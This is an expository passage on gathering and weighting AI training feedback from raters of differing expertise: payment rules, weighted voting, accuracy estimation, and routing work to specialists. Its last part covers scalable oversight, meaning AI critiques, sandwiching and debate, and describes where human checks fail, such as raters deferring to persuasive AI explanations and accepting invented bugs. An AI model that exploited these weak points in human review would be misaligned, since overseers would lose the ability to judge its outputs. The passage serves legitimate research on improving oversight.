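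### Paying people to admit that they are unsure

Raters have a reason to guess if skips earn nothing, but no reason to do the work if a skip pays as much as an answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a payment rule that avoids both problems. Each rater's bonus depends on their responses to hidden test questions. In one example with three test questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer, up to 80 cents, but falls to zero if any answer is wrong. Choosing "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged.

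Suppose a rater thinks she has a probability p of being right. If she answers, the bonus doubles with probability p and otherwise disappears, so on average it changes by a factor of 2p. Answering pays only if p is above 0.5. A company that wants a different threshold, T, can multiply the bonus by 1/T for each correct answer, and answering then pays only if p is above T. The full rule is

bonus = M × T^s if no test answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise

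Here M is the maximum bonus and s is the number of test questions the rater skips.

A threshold of 0.5 doesn't help when raters choose between two answers, because random guesses are already right half the time. If T were 0.75 and the maximum stayed the same, the bonus would start at 33.75 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80. Answering a sore throat item, where the generalist is right 90 percent of the time, would raise her expected bonus by 20 percent. Answering a heart valve item, where she is right 55 percent of the time, would cut it by 27 percent, so she should skip it.

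Shah and Zhou proved that no rule milder than taking away the whole bonus for one mistake can meet two conditions. First, raters must always do best by answering when their confidence is above T and skipping when it is below. Second, anyone who gets every attempted test question wrong must receive the minimum payment, which they call "no free lunch". This second condition seems very lenient, since it applies only to people who got nothing right.

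The proof starts with a rater whose confidence is exactly T. She must have no reason to prefer answering to skipping, so

payment for skipping = T × payment if right + (1 − T) × payment if wrong

Under the no-free-lunch condition, a rater who gets one test question wrong and skips the rest receives only the minimum payment, which can be set at zero. If she answers one of the skipped questions instead, the weighted average of her payments for a right and a wrong answer must still be zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero. The same argument applies to each remaining question, so one wrong answer always forfeits the whole bonus.

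Shah and Zhou also proved that their rule pays random guessers the least of all the rules that reward honest skipping. With three test questions and two options each, a guesser can expect 10 of the 80 cents. If the company instead added up a payment for each correct answer, the guesser could expect 40 cents. People who skip everything still collect the starting bonus, which at a threshold of 0.75 is 33.75 cents with three test questions but only 4.5 cents with ten.

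Nine experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the double-or-nothing rule on tasks from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 people worked under each of three payment schemes. The first paid a fixed amount per correct answer and had no skip option. The second combined the double-or-nothing bonus with an "I'm not sure" button, and the third offered several levels of confidence with a similar bonus. People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and in most experiments the total cost was the same or lower.

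Skipping leaves fewer answers, which could outweigh the benefit of fewer errors. To test this, Shah and Zhou took majority votes among 3 to 11 people in the five multiple-choice experiments. The groups that could skip usually still made fewer errors, in many cases half as many or fewer.

No group in these experiments had the skip button with ordinary pay, so the results don't show how much the bonus contributed. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They did not expect people to understand the payment rule fully after a few tasks, and they doubted that moderately different payments would have changed the results much. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having the button and a clear warning about guessing.

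The theorem also assumes that people know how confident they should be and try to earn as much as possible on average. The physicist would confidently answer the p-value question and lose her bonus, and someone who hates losing a bonus may skip too often. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) models how cognitive biases affect both honest workers and spammers under a payment rule that encourages skipping.

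For chatbot rating, the rule would suit a bonus but not a wage, because one mistake can wipe out the money and raters need a dependable income. In the experiments, everyone also received a small fixed payment. The test questions need definite answers, so the rule doesn't apply to matters of taste. Shah and Zhou also suggest using skips to identify questions that need more attention, which the vendors' rules don't do. Questions that many people skip are probably difficult, so the company can send them to an expert or collect more answers from non-experts.

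### Scoring facts and style separately

Part of the dispute at GlobalLogic arises because a rater may understand only some of an answer. A rating form can allow for this by separating questions about the facts, which include a "can't tell" option, from questions about clarity, tone and layout. The novelist could then say that the 600-milligram paracetamol answer is easier to follow without endorsing the dose.

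NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 come fairly close to this. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, and length, and then give an overall score. They also tick boxes for specific faults, including incorrect information and omitting something the prompt asked for. A generalist can often spot such an omission in any subject. But the correctness scale has no "can't tell" option, and the overall score has to take everything into account.

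The guidelines also put correctness ahead of clarity, but a rater who can't check the facts will see a tie on correctness and choose by clarity. The company would then have no way of knowing that the preference was not based on the facts.

Asking raters to score accuracy and style separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge them independently, as experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji showed. A company can test this by showing different raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the dose. If a group of raters gives both versions the same factual scores, the company should ignore those scores and keep the group's style scores.

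Good style also must not make up for wrong facts. Averaging the two scores gives a 3 to an answer with 1 for facts and 5 for style, the same as a correct but clumsy answer with 5 for facts and 1 for style. It would be safer to use style scores only to choose among answers that a specialist has marked as correct.

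## How should feedback from raters of unequal expertise be combined?

A company should weight each label by its estimate of how often that rater is right about that kind of item. Raters can also share a mistake that no weighting removes. In subjects that few generalists know, one specialist label usually costs less than the generalist labels needed to match its accuracy.

Such weights make sense only when an answer can be right or wrong, so that raters provide evidence in the sense that Coyne describes.

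### Weighted voting

Suppose a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time prefers answer A, while five generalists who are each right 60 percent of the time all prefer B. A simple vote picks B by five to one. But the specialist is nine times as likely to prefer A when A is better as when B is better (0.9 against 0.1). Each generalist is only 1.5 times as likely to prefer B when B is better as when A is better (0.6 against 0.4), and for all five together the ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Because 9 is larger than 7.6, A is slightly more likely to be the better answer.

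Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each vote this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the rater's accuracy, and the answer with the larger total weight wins. The specialist's vote weighs 2.20 and each generalist's 0.41, so five unanimous generalists total 2.03 and lose to the specialist, while six total 2.43 and win. Both decisions are close, since the specialist would be right 54 percent of the time against five and 44 percent against six. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

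Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes. Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that this holds if the raters' accuracies are known, each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and the raters err independently. Of the assumptions about the votes, they consider only independence truly restrictive, because a company can easily estimate from data how often each answer wins.

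Raters who all find the same wrong answer appealing are not independent. Suppose that on one item in five the generalists all follow a shared preference, such as for the warmer answer, and that this preference is right 60 percent of the time. On the other items they judge independently. Each generalist is still right 60 percent of the time, so their individual records don't change. But six unanimous generalists now have a combined weight of only 0.64, and a specialist who disagrees with them is right 83 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when the generalists judge every item independently.

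The weight falls so far because six independent raters of this quality would all agree on only about 5 percent of items, so most unanimous verdicts come from the shared impression. With a hundred generalists, practically all unanimous verdicts would come from it, and such a verdict would carry no more weight than one generalist's vote.

### Estimating accuracy from test items

A company can estimate p from hidden test items, but a short record gives a very uncertain weight. A rater who gets 20 out of 25 right has an estimated weight of 1.39, but the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 3.18. A rater who gets 10 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and therefore an infinite weight, which would overrule all the other raters.

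When raters have short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus a half. This weight is never infinite, but it gives outstanding raters too little influence. A rater who is always right would count only five times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, for panels of AI judges, using a fixed set of known answers to calibrate the whole panel was usually better than using it to remove the least accurate judges. This fits the formula, in which even a rater who is right 60 percent of the time adds something. The result may not carry over to human raters, who have to be paid for each label.

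Test items are also scarce in preference work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no established right answer to be checked against, although studies have estimated that more than 20 percent of labels in many datasets are wrong or inconsistent.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no answer key. It estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracies together, using each estimate to improve the other. Suppose four raters, W, X, Y and Z, judge six items.

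| Item | W | X | Y | Z | Chance that A is better, from the votes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 50% | 78% |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | 25% | 5% |

The method first treats the share of votes for A as the chance that A is better. It then estimates each rater's accuracy by averaging the chances that their verdicts were right. For W these are 100, 75, 75, 100, 50 and 75 percent, which average 79 percent. X also gets 79 percent, Y gets 63 and Z gets 71.

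Next, the method recalculates each item by weighted voting with those accuracies. On item 5, where the raters were tied, W and X have a combined weight of 2.67 against 1.40 for Y and Z, so the chance that A is better rises to 78 percent. The method then uses the new chances to re-estimate the accuracies, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Estimated accuracy | W | X | Y | Z |
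|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 79% | 79% | 63% | 71% |
| Second round | 93% | 93% | 53% | 70% |
| Third round | 99% | 99% | 50% | 67% |

W and X never disagree, so their estimated accuracies rise towards 100 percent. If they are careful raters, the method has identified them without an answer key. But suppose Y is a pharmacist, and items 3, 5 and 6 are about drug interactions on which W and X both wrongly chose the more reassuring answer. Y is then right on all three but gets the same score as someone flipping a coin. The method measures agreement, which indicates accuracy only if raters make different mistakes.

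A programme can reduce this risk by adding items with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the verdicts of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 items that people had labelled. It also smoothed the accuracy estimates, which keeps a short run of agreement from pushing one to 100 percent. In the example above, a few drug questions checked by other pharmacists would have shown that Y was the rater to trust.

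The full method is more detailed than this example. It gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy, so it can represent someone who calls too many ties. The chance that the true verdict on an item is t is then proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, label 1) × C₂(t, label 2) × …

where π(t) is how common verdict t is overall, and C₁(t, label 1) is how often the first rater gives that label when the truth is t. The method has no term for how hard an item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a 2009 method that gives each rater one ability and each item one difficulty, but assumes that raters err equally in both directions.

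Neither version allows for a rater who is good at physics and poor at medicine. Peter Welinder and colleagues dealt with this in 2010 by giving each item a position along several dimensions and each rater a separate sensitivity to each dimension. In their model, a rater sees a noisy version of the item, weights each dimension by their sensitivity to it, and says yes if the total passes a personal threshold. In one test, people judged whether photographs showed a duck, and the model could separate those who confused ducks with grebes from those who didn't. A company could use the same idea to give the superconductor physicist a high weight on white dwarfs and a low one on paracetamol. But it would need enough labels from her in both subjects, and the estimates of her expertise would still be based on her agreement with other people.

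### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought the idea into RLHF. They added a reliability, β, to the usual formula for preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

When β is 0, the rater chooses between the two answers at random, and as β grows, the rater picks the answer with the higher reward more consistently. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that standard RLHF uses the same β for every rater. Daniels-Koch and Freedman made β depend on both the rater and the item.

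The physicist is right 95 percent of the time on the star, 75 percent on the p-value and 55 percent on the drug dose. If the better answer's reward is one point higher in each case, her β is 2.94, 1.10 and 0.20. These are also her voting weights, because β times the gap in rewards equals ln(p / (1 − p)). In a reward model given these values and starting from equal rewards, her label on the star would initially move the rewards about 15 times as much as her label on the dose.

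Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated movement tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Their four "teachers" were formulas that compared two clips of movement. Each teacher was most reliable at one point, with reliability falling away in a bell curve:

β(clip 1, clip 2) = a × exp(−‖b × ([g(clip 1), g(clip 2)] − c)‖²)

The function g gives the feature of the movement on which expertise depends, c is the centre of the teacher's field, b sets how narrow the field is, and a is the maximum reliability, which they set to 1. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make teachers more reliable further from their field.) They spaced the four centres evenly and made the fields wide enough that at least one teacher would be reliable on any pair of similar clips.

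They then trained PEBBLE, a leading RLHF algorithm at the time, with different rules for choosing the teacher and the clips. Each score is an average over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Who judged each pair | How the pairs were chosen | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | Reward models disagreed about them | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The teacher with the highest β | Reward models disagreed about them | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
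| The teacher with the highest β | The clips were similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| The teacher with the highest β | A mix of both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the best teacher more than tripled the walker score, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The cartpole score nearly doubled, but results varied so much between runs that, with only five runs per method, this gain could be due to chance.

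The choice of clips matters because when one clip comes from the first teacher's field and the other from the third's, none of the four teachers can compare them reliably. Choosing similar clips avoids such pairs, but it also tends to select pairs that give the reward model little information, which may be why this method did worse on cartpole. Two chatbot answers usually respond to the same prompt, so the closest equivalent to such a pair is a prompt that spans two fields. For example, judging answers about whether a pharmacist is legally liable for a wrong dose takes both a pharmacist and a lawyer.

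The experiment suggests how much routing could achieve if everything about the raters were known. The program looked up each teacher's exact β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with people. The teachers also made only random mistakes, whereas real raters can misjudge an item in the same direction. The tasks were also far simpler than judging text.

### When the most reliable rater isn't the best one to ask

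Always choosing the rater with the highest β can be a mistake. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable rater is often more informative, because how often they make mistakes shows how far apart two answers are. A rater with a β of 50 picks the better answer more than 99 percent of the time, whether it is ahead by one point or a tenth of a point. A rater with a β of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time when it is ahead by one point and 52 percent when it is ahead by a tenth, so enough labels from this rater can distinguish a large gap from a small one.

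This is useful for training a reward model, which requires the sizes of the gaps between answers. It is little help to a company that only wants to know which dose is safe. It also depends on raters making fewer errors as the gap widens, which may not happen, because a generalist who doesn't know the safe dose may be as unsure about a dangerous answer as about a slightly wrong one.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the time or money each question takes. In its main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask one of three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50, which kind of paper is more relevant. Each question takes a day, during which the student reads nothing. The program did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. In a second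 example, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests priced from $1.20 to $62, and the program identified the most effective of the simulated vaccines while using the expensive tests sparingly.

Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. The company gives raters the same pair of answers, one of them known to be better, and records the share of the time, P, that each rater picks the worse one. The estimate is ln(1/P − 1), which is also the voting weight. In simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater scores 1, so the estimate would be good enough to tell an expert from someone guessing but not to rank similar raters.

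The method tracks every possible set of rewards, which is feasible for three kinds of paper but not for a language model. Freedman and colleagues call extending it to neural networks a significant engineering challenge. They also warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and lead a company to stop asking some groups for feedback.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

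Researchers have since applied the simpler methods to language models. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran Dawid and Skene's method on the labels in MultiPref, which come from 227 crowdworkers and specialists. They dropped items that the method classified as ties and gave more weight to items on which reliable raters agreed. They then trained models with three related techniques, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model.

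A Llama model trained with ordinary DPO scored 43.7 percent on Arena-Hard, and one trained with the reliability estimates scored 46.6 percent. Across the two base models and three techniques, the Arena-Hard score rose in four comparisons on MultiPref and fell slightly in two. The reliability estimates seem to matter more than the extra weight for agreement, since the Llama model scored 42.5 percent without the estimates and 45.4 percent without the weighting.

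Some of the gain may come from discarding disputed items. The method classed 29 percent of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the items on which raters had said they were least confident, the score rose to 45.2, about half the method's improvement. Recording raters' confidence takes almost no effort, so it is a strong alternative to the statistical method.

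The estimated reliabilities averaged 0.65, with some raters below 0.4. Most of those low-scoring raters had labelled very few items, so their scores reflect limited data more than poor skill. A company that dismissed people on such scores would mostly dismiss newcomers. The method also has no term for difficulty, so raters who receive mainly hard questions will probably get lower scores, although Huang and colleagues believe it doesn't penalise raters who get ambiguous items.

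*RE-PO* (2025) also estimated a reliability for each of the 227 raters, updating it while the language model trained. It found a reliable majority and a sizeable minority that deserved less weight, and the pattern held for two base models. Both projects give each rater one reliability for all subjects. This can distinguish careful raters from careless ones, but the physicist, who knows about stars but not drug doses, would get the same weight on both.

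*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model that leaves out the raters. The model has four components, each free to learn a different standard of judgment, and it sets the weight given to each. These components are the method's "experts", not people. On simulated movement tasks, the method had the best average score in every group. The components can keep conflicting standards apart, but the method does not identify which standard is correct.

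### One specialist or several generalists?

The idea that a few cheap labels can replace an expensive one goes back to Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Mechanical Turk a total of $2 for 7,000 labels, which rated newspaper headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, with ten workers per headline. On average, it took the mean of four workers' ratings to match the experts' ratings as closely as a single expert did. The number was two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise, while for fear even ten workers were not enough.

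The workers sometimes did better than the experts. In another task, they identified which sense of "president" a sentence used. Their majority disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 examples, and in that case nine of the ten workers had voted against a label that turned out to be wrong.

But most people can recognise an angry headline, so these workers already had the knowledge they needed and averaging only had to remove noise. The next table gives the number of independent generalists whose majority vote would be as accurate as a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time. This number grows quickly as the generalists' accuracy falls. The table's costs assume six minutes per label at the advertised rates of $15 an hour for generalists and $90 for specialists, so a generalist's label costs $1.50 and a specialist's costs $9.

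| Each generalist's accuracy | Labels needed | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | $7.50 |
| 70% | 9 | $13.50 |
| 60% | 41 | $61.50 |
| 55% | about 160 | about $240 |

Generalists are the cheaper choice when their accuracy is above roughly 75 percent. The threshold for comparing two models was lower, at 66 percent, because mistakes on one item could offset mistakes on another, whereas here each item has to be right. The table also assumes that errors are independent, which favours the generalists. However, the specialist's $9 leaves out the cost of finding specialists and checking their credentials, which favours the specialists.

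### How many raters are enough?

Many projects collect three to five labels per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this practice to Snow and colleagues' work on labelling training data, and argue that the practice doesn't suit evaluating finished models. They used patterns from real ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness to simulate comparisons between a model that matched people's responses perfectly and one with 10 to 40 percent noise mixed in. For a fixed number of labels, they varied the number of items and the number of raters per item.

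The best way to split labels between more items and more raters per item depends on what the company measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's summary of the work, recommends more items for checking a model against the majority verdict and more raters per item, often over ten, for capturing the range of opinion. With the right split, about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. The worse model in these simulations was at least 10 percent noise, so comparing two models that are closer together will probably take more labels.

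*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, suggests that such budgets are too low when each rater labels many items. Someone who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next, so 20 labels from one person contain less information than 20 from different people. When the researchers accounted for this in a collection of social media comments that the same raters had judged in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to detect a worse model by its accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

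These results concern judgments on which people legitimately differ, and the simulations don't model rater expertise. Fifty generalists would give a very precise estimate of how safe an answer about heart valves looks to generalists, which may differ from how safe it is.

### A routing procedure

The following procedure uses weights and extra raters where they work, and saves specialists for the rest.

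1. **Sort the items by subject, and separate facts from taste.** For questions of taste, ask a sample of the intended users and count them equally. If an item involves both, as the paracetamol answers do, ask about the dose and the wording separately.

2. **Measure each group's accuracy in each subject.** Use hidden items on which several specialists agree. Testing a whole pool is much cheaper than testing every rater, since 40 generalists can share 400 test items at ten each. Use the pool's accuracy for newcomers, and move gradually to a rater's own record as it grows.

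3. **Send an item straight to a specialist if generalists are right less than about 75 percent of the time in its subject.** The threshold follows from a sixfold difference in pay and should change with it.

4. **Give every other item to two generalists who can't see each other's answers.** Accept their verdict if they agree, and ask a specialist if they don't. With 1,000 items and generalists who are each right 80 percent of the time, they will agree on about 680 and be right on 94 percent of those. The other 320 go to the specialist. This costs $5,880 and gets about 93 percent of the items right, compared with $9,000 and 90 percent if the specialist judges everything. The saving will be smaller if the specialist also finds the disputed items harder. With generalists who are right only 60 percent of the time, the same procedure would cost $7,320 and get just 79 percent right, which is why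 step 3 comes first.

5. **Have a specialist recheck some of the items on which the generalists agreed.** Disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake, so the company has to look for one. Rechecking 100 items adds $900. If the generalists' errors really are independent, the specialist should contradict them about 15 times, partly through the specialist's own mistakes. If it happens 25 times or more, the generalists probably share an error, and the company should move that subject to step 3.

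6. **Divide items that span two fields between two specialists.** The pharmacist can judge the dose and the lawyer the liability. If the company can't find anyone for one of the parts, it should leave that part unrated and record the gap, so that nobody later mistakes a lack of labels for a lack of errors.

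## Can tools and AI assistance stand in for specialist knowledge?

Tools and AI assistance can stand in for specialist knowledge when an error is hard to notice but easy to confirm once it is pointed out. They help much less when confirming the error also takes expertise. People also rely on AI help. In two experiments from 2025, people with AI assistance did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone.

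### Web search and better instructions

Web search works quite well if raters have time for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave ten people 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and got 73 percent right. In the team's other experiment, people who answered similar questions without looking anything up got 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

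Individual scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored almost 90 percent, and two others scored 50 and 58, so a company would still have to find out who is good at research. Paying people to search isn't cheap either. The team paid participants in its main experiment $17.50 a question, almost twice what a specialist earns in six minutes at the advertised $90 an hour. Some questions are also hard to answer by searching, such as those in GPQA, where skilled non-experts with web access did little better than chance.

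Better instructions and feedback can also improve raters' work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year. Both groups wrote conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and they corrected its replies. The seven in-house annotators could message the researchers and get personal replies, while the forty outside annotators had to send questions through an agency, which passed the answers back in batches.

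In the pilot, both the in-house group and the outside group wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers then improved the instructions and added hints to the software that appeared, for example, when a conversation relied on too few documents. Afterwards, the in-house group corrected an average of 7.0 replies per conversation and the outside group 3.0. Reviewers accepted 87 percent of the in-house group's conversations and 69 percent of the outside group's.

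Direct feedback probably explains only part of that gap. The in-house group had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside group was paid per accepted conversation and so had a reason to hurry. The reviewers also came from the in-house group. Raters can learn from such feedback what the company wants, such as checking every dose against a source, but they still have to understand the source.

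### AI critiques

A critique is a model-written list of possible errors in an answer, each tied to a particular passage. It lets a rater check specific claims instead of searching the whole answer for mistakes. For example, a generalist might never suspect an answer that tells a user not to worry about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. If the critique includes the warning that ibuprofen can make some of those tablets less effective, the generalist can confirm this in a couple of minutes.

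OpenAI tested AI assistance on code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded them. The contractors then rated critiques of those programs, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the ratings. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the path began with those letters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would get through, which a rater could confirm by creating one.

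CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second trainer preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60 percent of the time.

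OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

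That danger is greater for generalists. CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did, and its longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The experienced programmers on the project could delete false claims, but a generalist who reads that a drug combination is dangerous may not be able to tell whether that is true. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well critiques would work for generalists. If every rater sees the same false claim, they can also all make the same mistake.

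OpenAI's later work puts the trade-off into a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer that can read a whole project and run the program. They want its comments to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment on a medical answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, a caught error saves $10, and a false alarm costs $4. Before the cost of checking, the comment is worth $4.40 on average. A specialist who can check it in one minute at $90 an hour costs $1.50, so the comment is worth having. A generalist who needs 20 minutes at $15 an hour costs $5, which is more than the comment is worth, even if the generalist reaches the right conclusion.

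Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. That suggests many of the comments were useful, but a change doesn't prove there was a bug. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee.

How a company presents AI help affects how far people rely on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts in AI answers, but that showing its verdict, confidence and explanation led to over-reliance. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This favours giving generalists a critique that quotes the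 drug leaflet over one that only states that the dose is wrong.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, proposed a way to measure whether non-experts with AI help can do an expert's job. It became known as sandwiching because researchers choose a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers using the model and any other permitted tools, but without expert help. Experts then assess how well the non-experts did.

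Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first such experiment by having people question a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. People with the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone, both on multiple-choice exam questions and on questions about long passages.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, which is that many people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and copied the chatbot when they didn't. People who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 percent of the questions, and the model gets 65 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. Copying the model on the rest gives 20 + 0.8 × 65, or 72 percent,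 which is seven points better than the model even though the person hasn't become any better at spotting its mistakes. If the model gets 95 percent right, the same strategy gives 96 percent, a gain of only one point.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects their 192 participants were unlikely to know. After participants chatted with GPT-3.5, their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent the model scored when asked the questions directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

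In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73 percent right and those without it 74 percent, about the same as the ten people who had used only the web. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, as was a group offered $15 for each correct answer. They may have confirmed some of the answer's true claims and taken that as support for its conclusion.

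### Debate before a non-expert

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a model with a strong incentive to find its opponent's mistakes will explain them well enough for someone who could not have found them. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that when debaters could quote a text the judges couldn't read, human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a simple baseline without debate. Quotations can supply the information those judges lacked, but a generalist who reads a quotation from a cardiology paper may still not understand it.

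Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with no hidden text. Non-experts chose a statement before and after reading a debate.

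| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a confidence-weighted vote in small groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they started below the 50 percent expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. They finished at 57.6 percent, not far above guessing. The percentages imply that there were about 92 of these judges, too few to rule out chance as the reason they finished ahead of those with a single adviser. By the (2p − 1)² measure, a label from someone with 57.6 percent accuracy is worth about 1/28 of one from a specialist with 90 percent accuracy.

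Filtering judgments by confidence could make debate more useful. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence, accuracy was 75 percent, but just over a quarter of the judgments met that threshold. A company could accept those and send the rest to specialists. Discussing the debate in groups did not help.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a way for a weaker model to label a stronger one's answers, cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight. In that comparison, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger.

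### Models as raters

A company can also have a model rate the item instead of a generalist. This already works well for applying written rules. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models and 165 crowdworkers with three political science PhD students on 14 classification tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their chance-corrected agreement with one another averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an agreement with the students between 0.47 and 0.64, and the crowdworkers agreed with them less.

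These models could therefore replace typical crowdworkers on such tasks, and perhaps careful readers too. They can't replace generalists when the company wants to learn how the raters themselves react. A model can predict whether users will find a story dull, but the company has to ask some users to check the prediction.

The evidence for replacing specialists is weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. With plain instructions, four models matched the experts' agreed labels 64 to 69 percent of the time on average. They reached 84 to 87 percent on contract clauses but 43 to 47 percent on another legal task. Telling the models to reason step by step usually lowered their accuracy slightly, while letting three models discuss their labels improved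 it.

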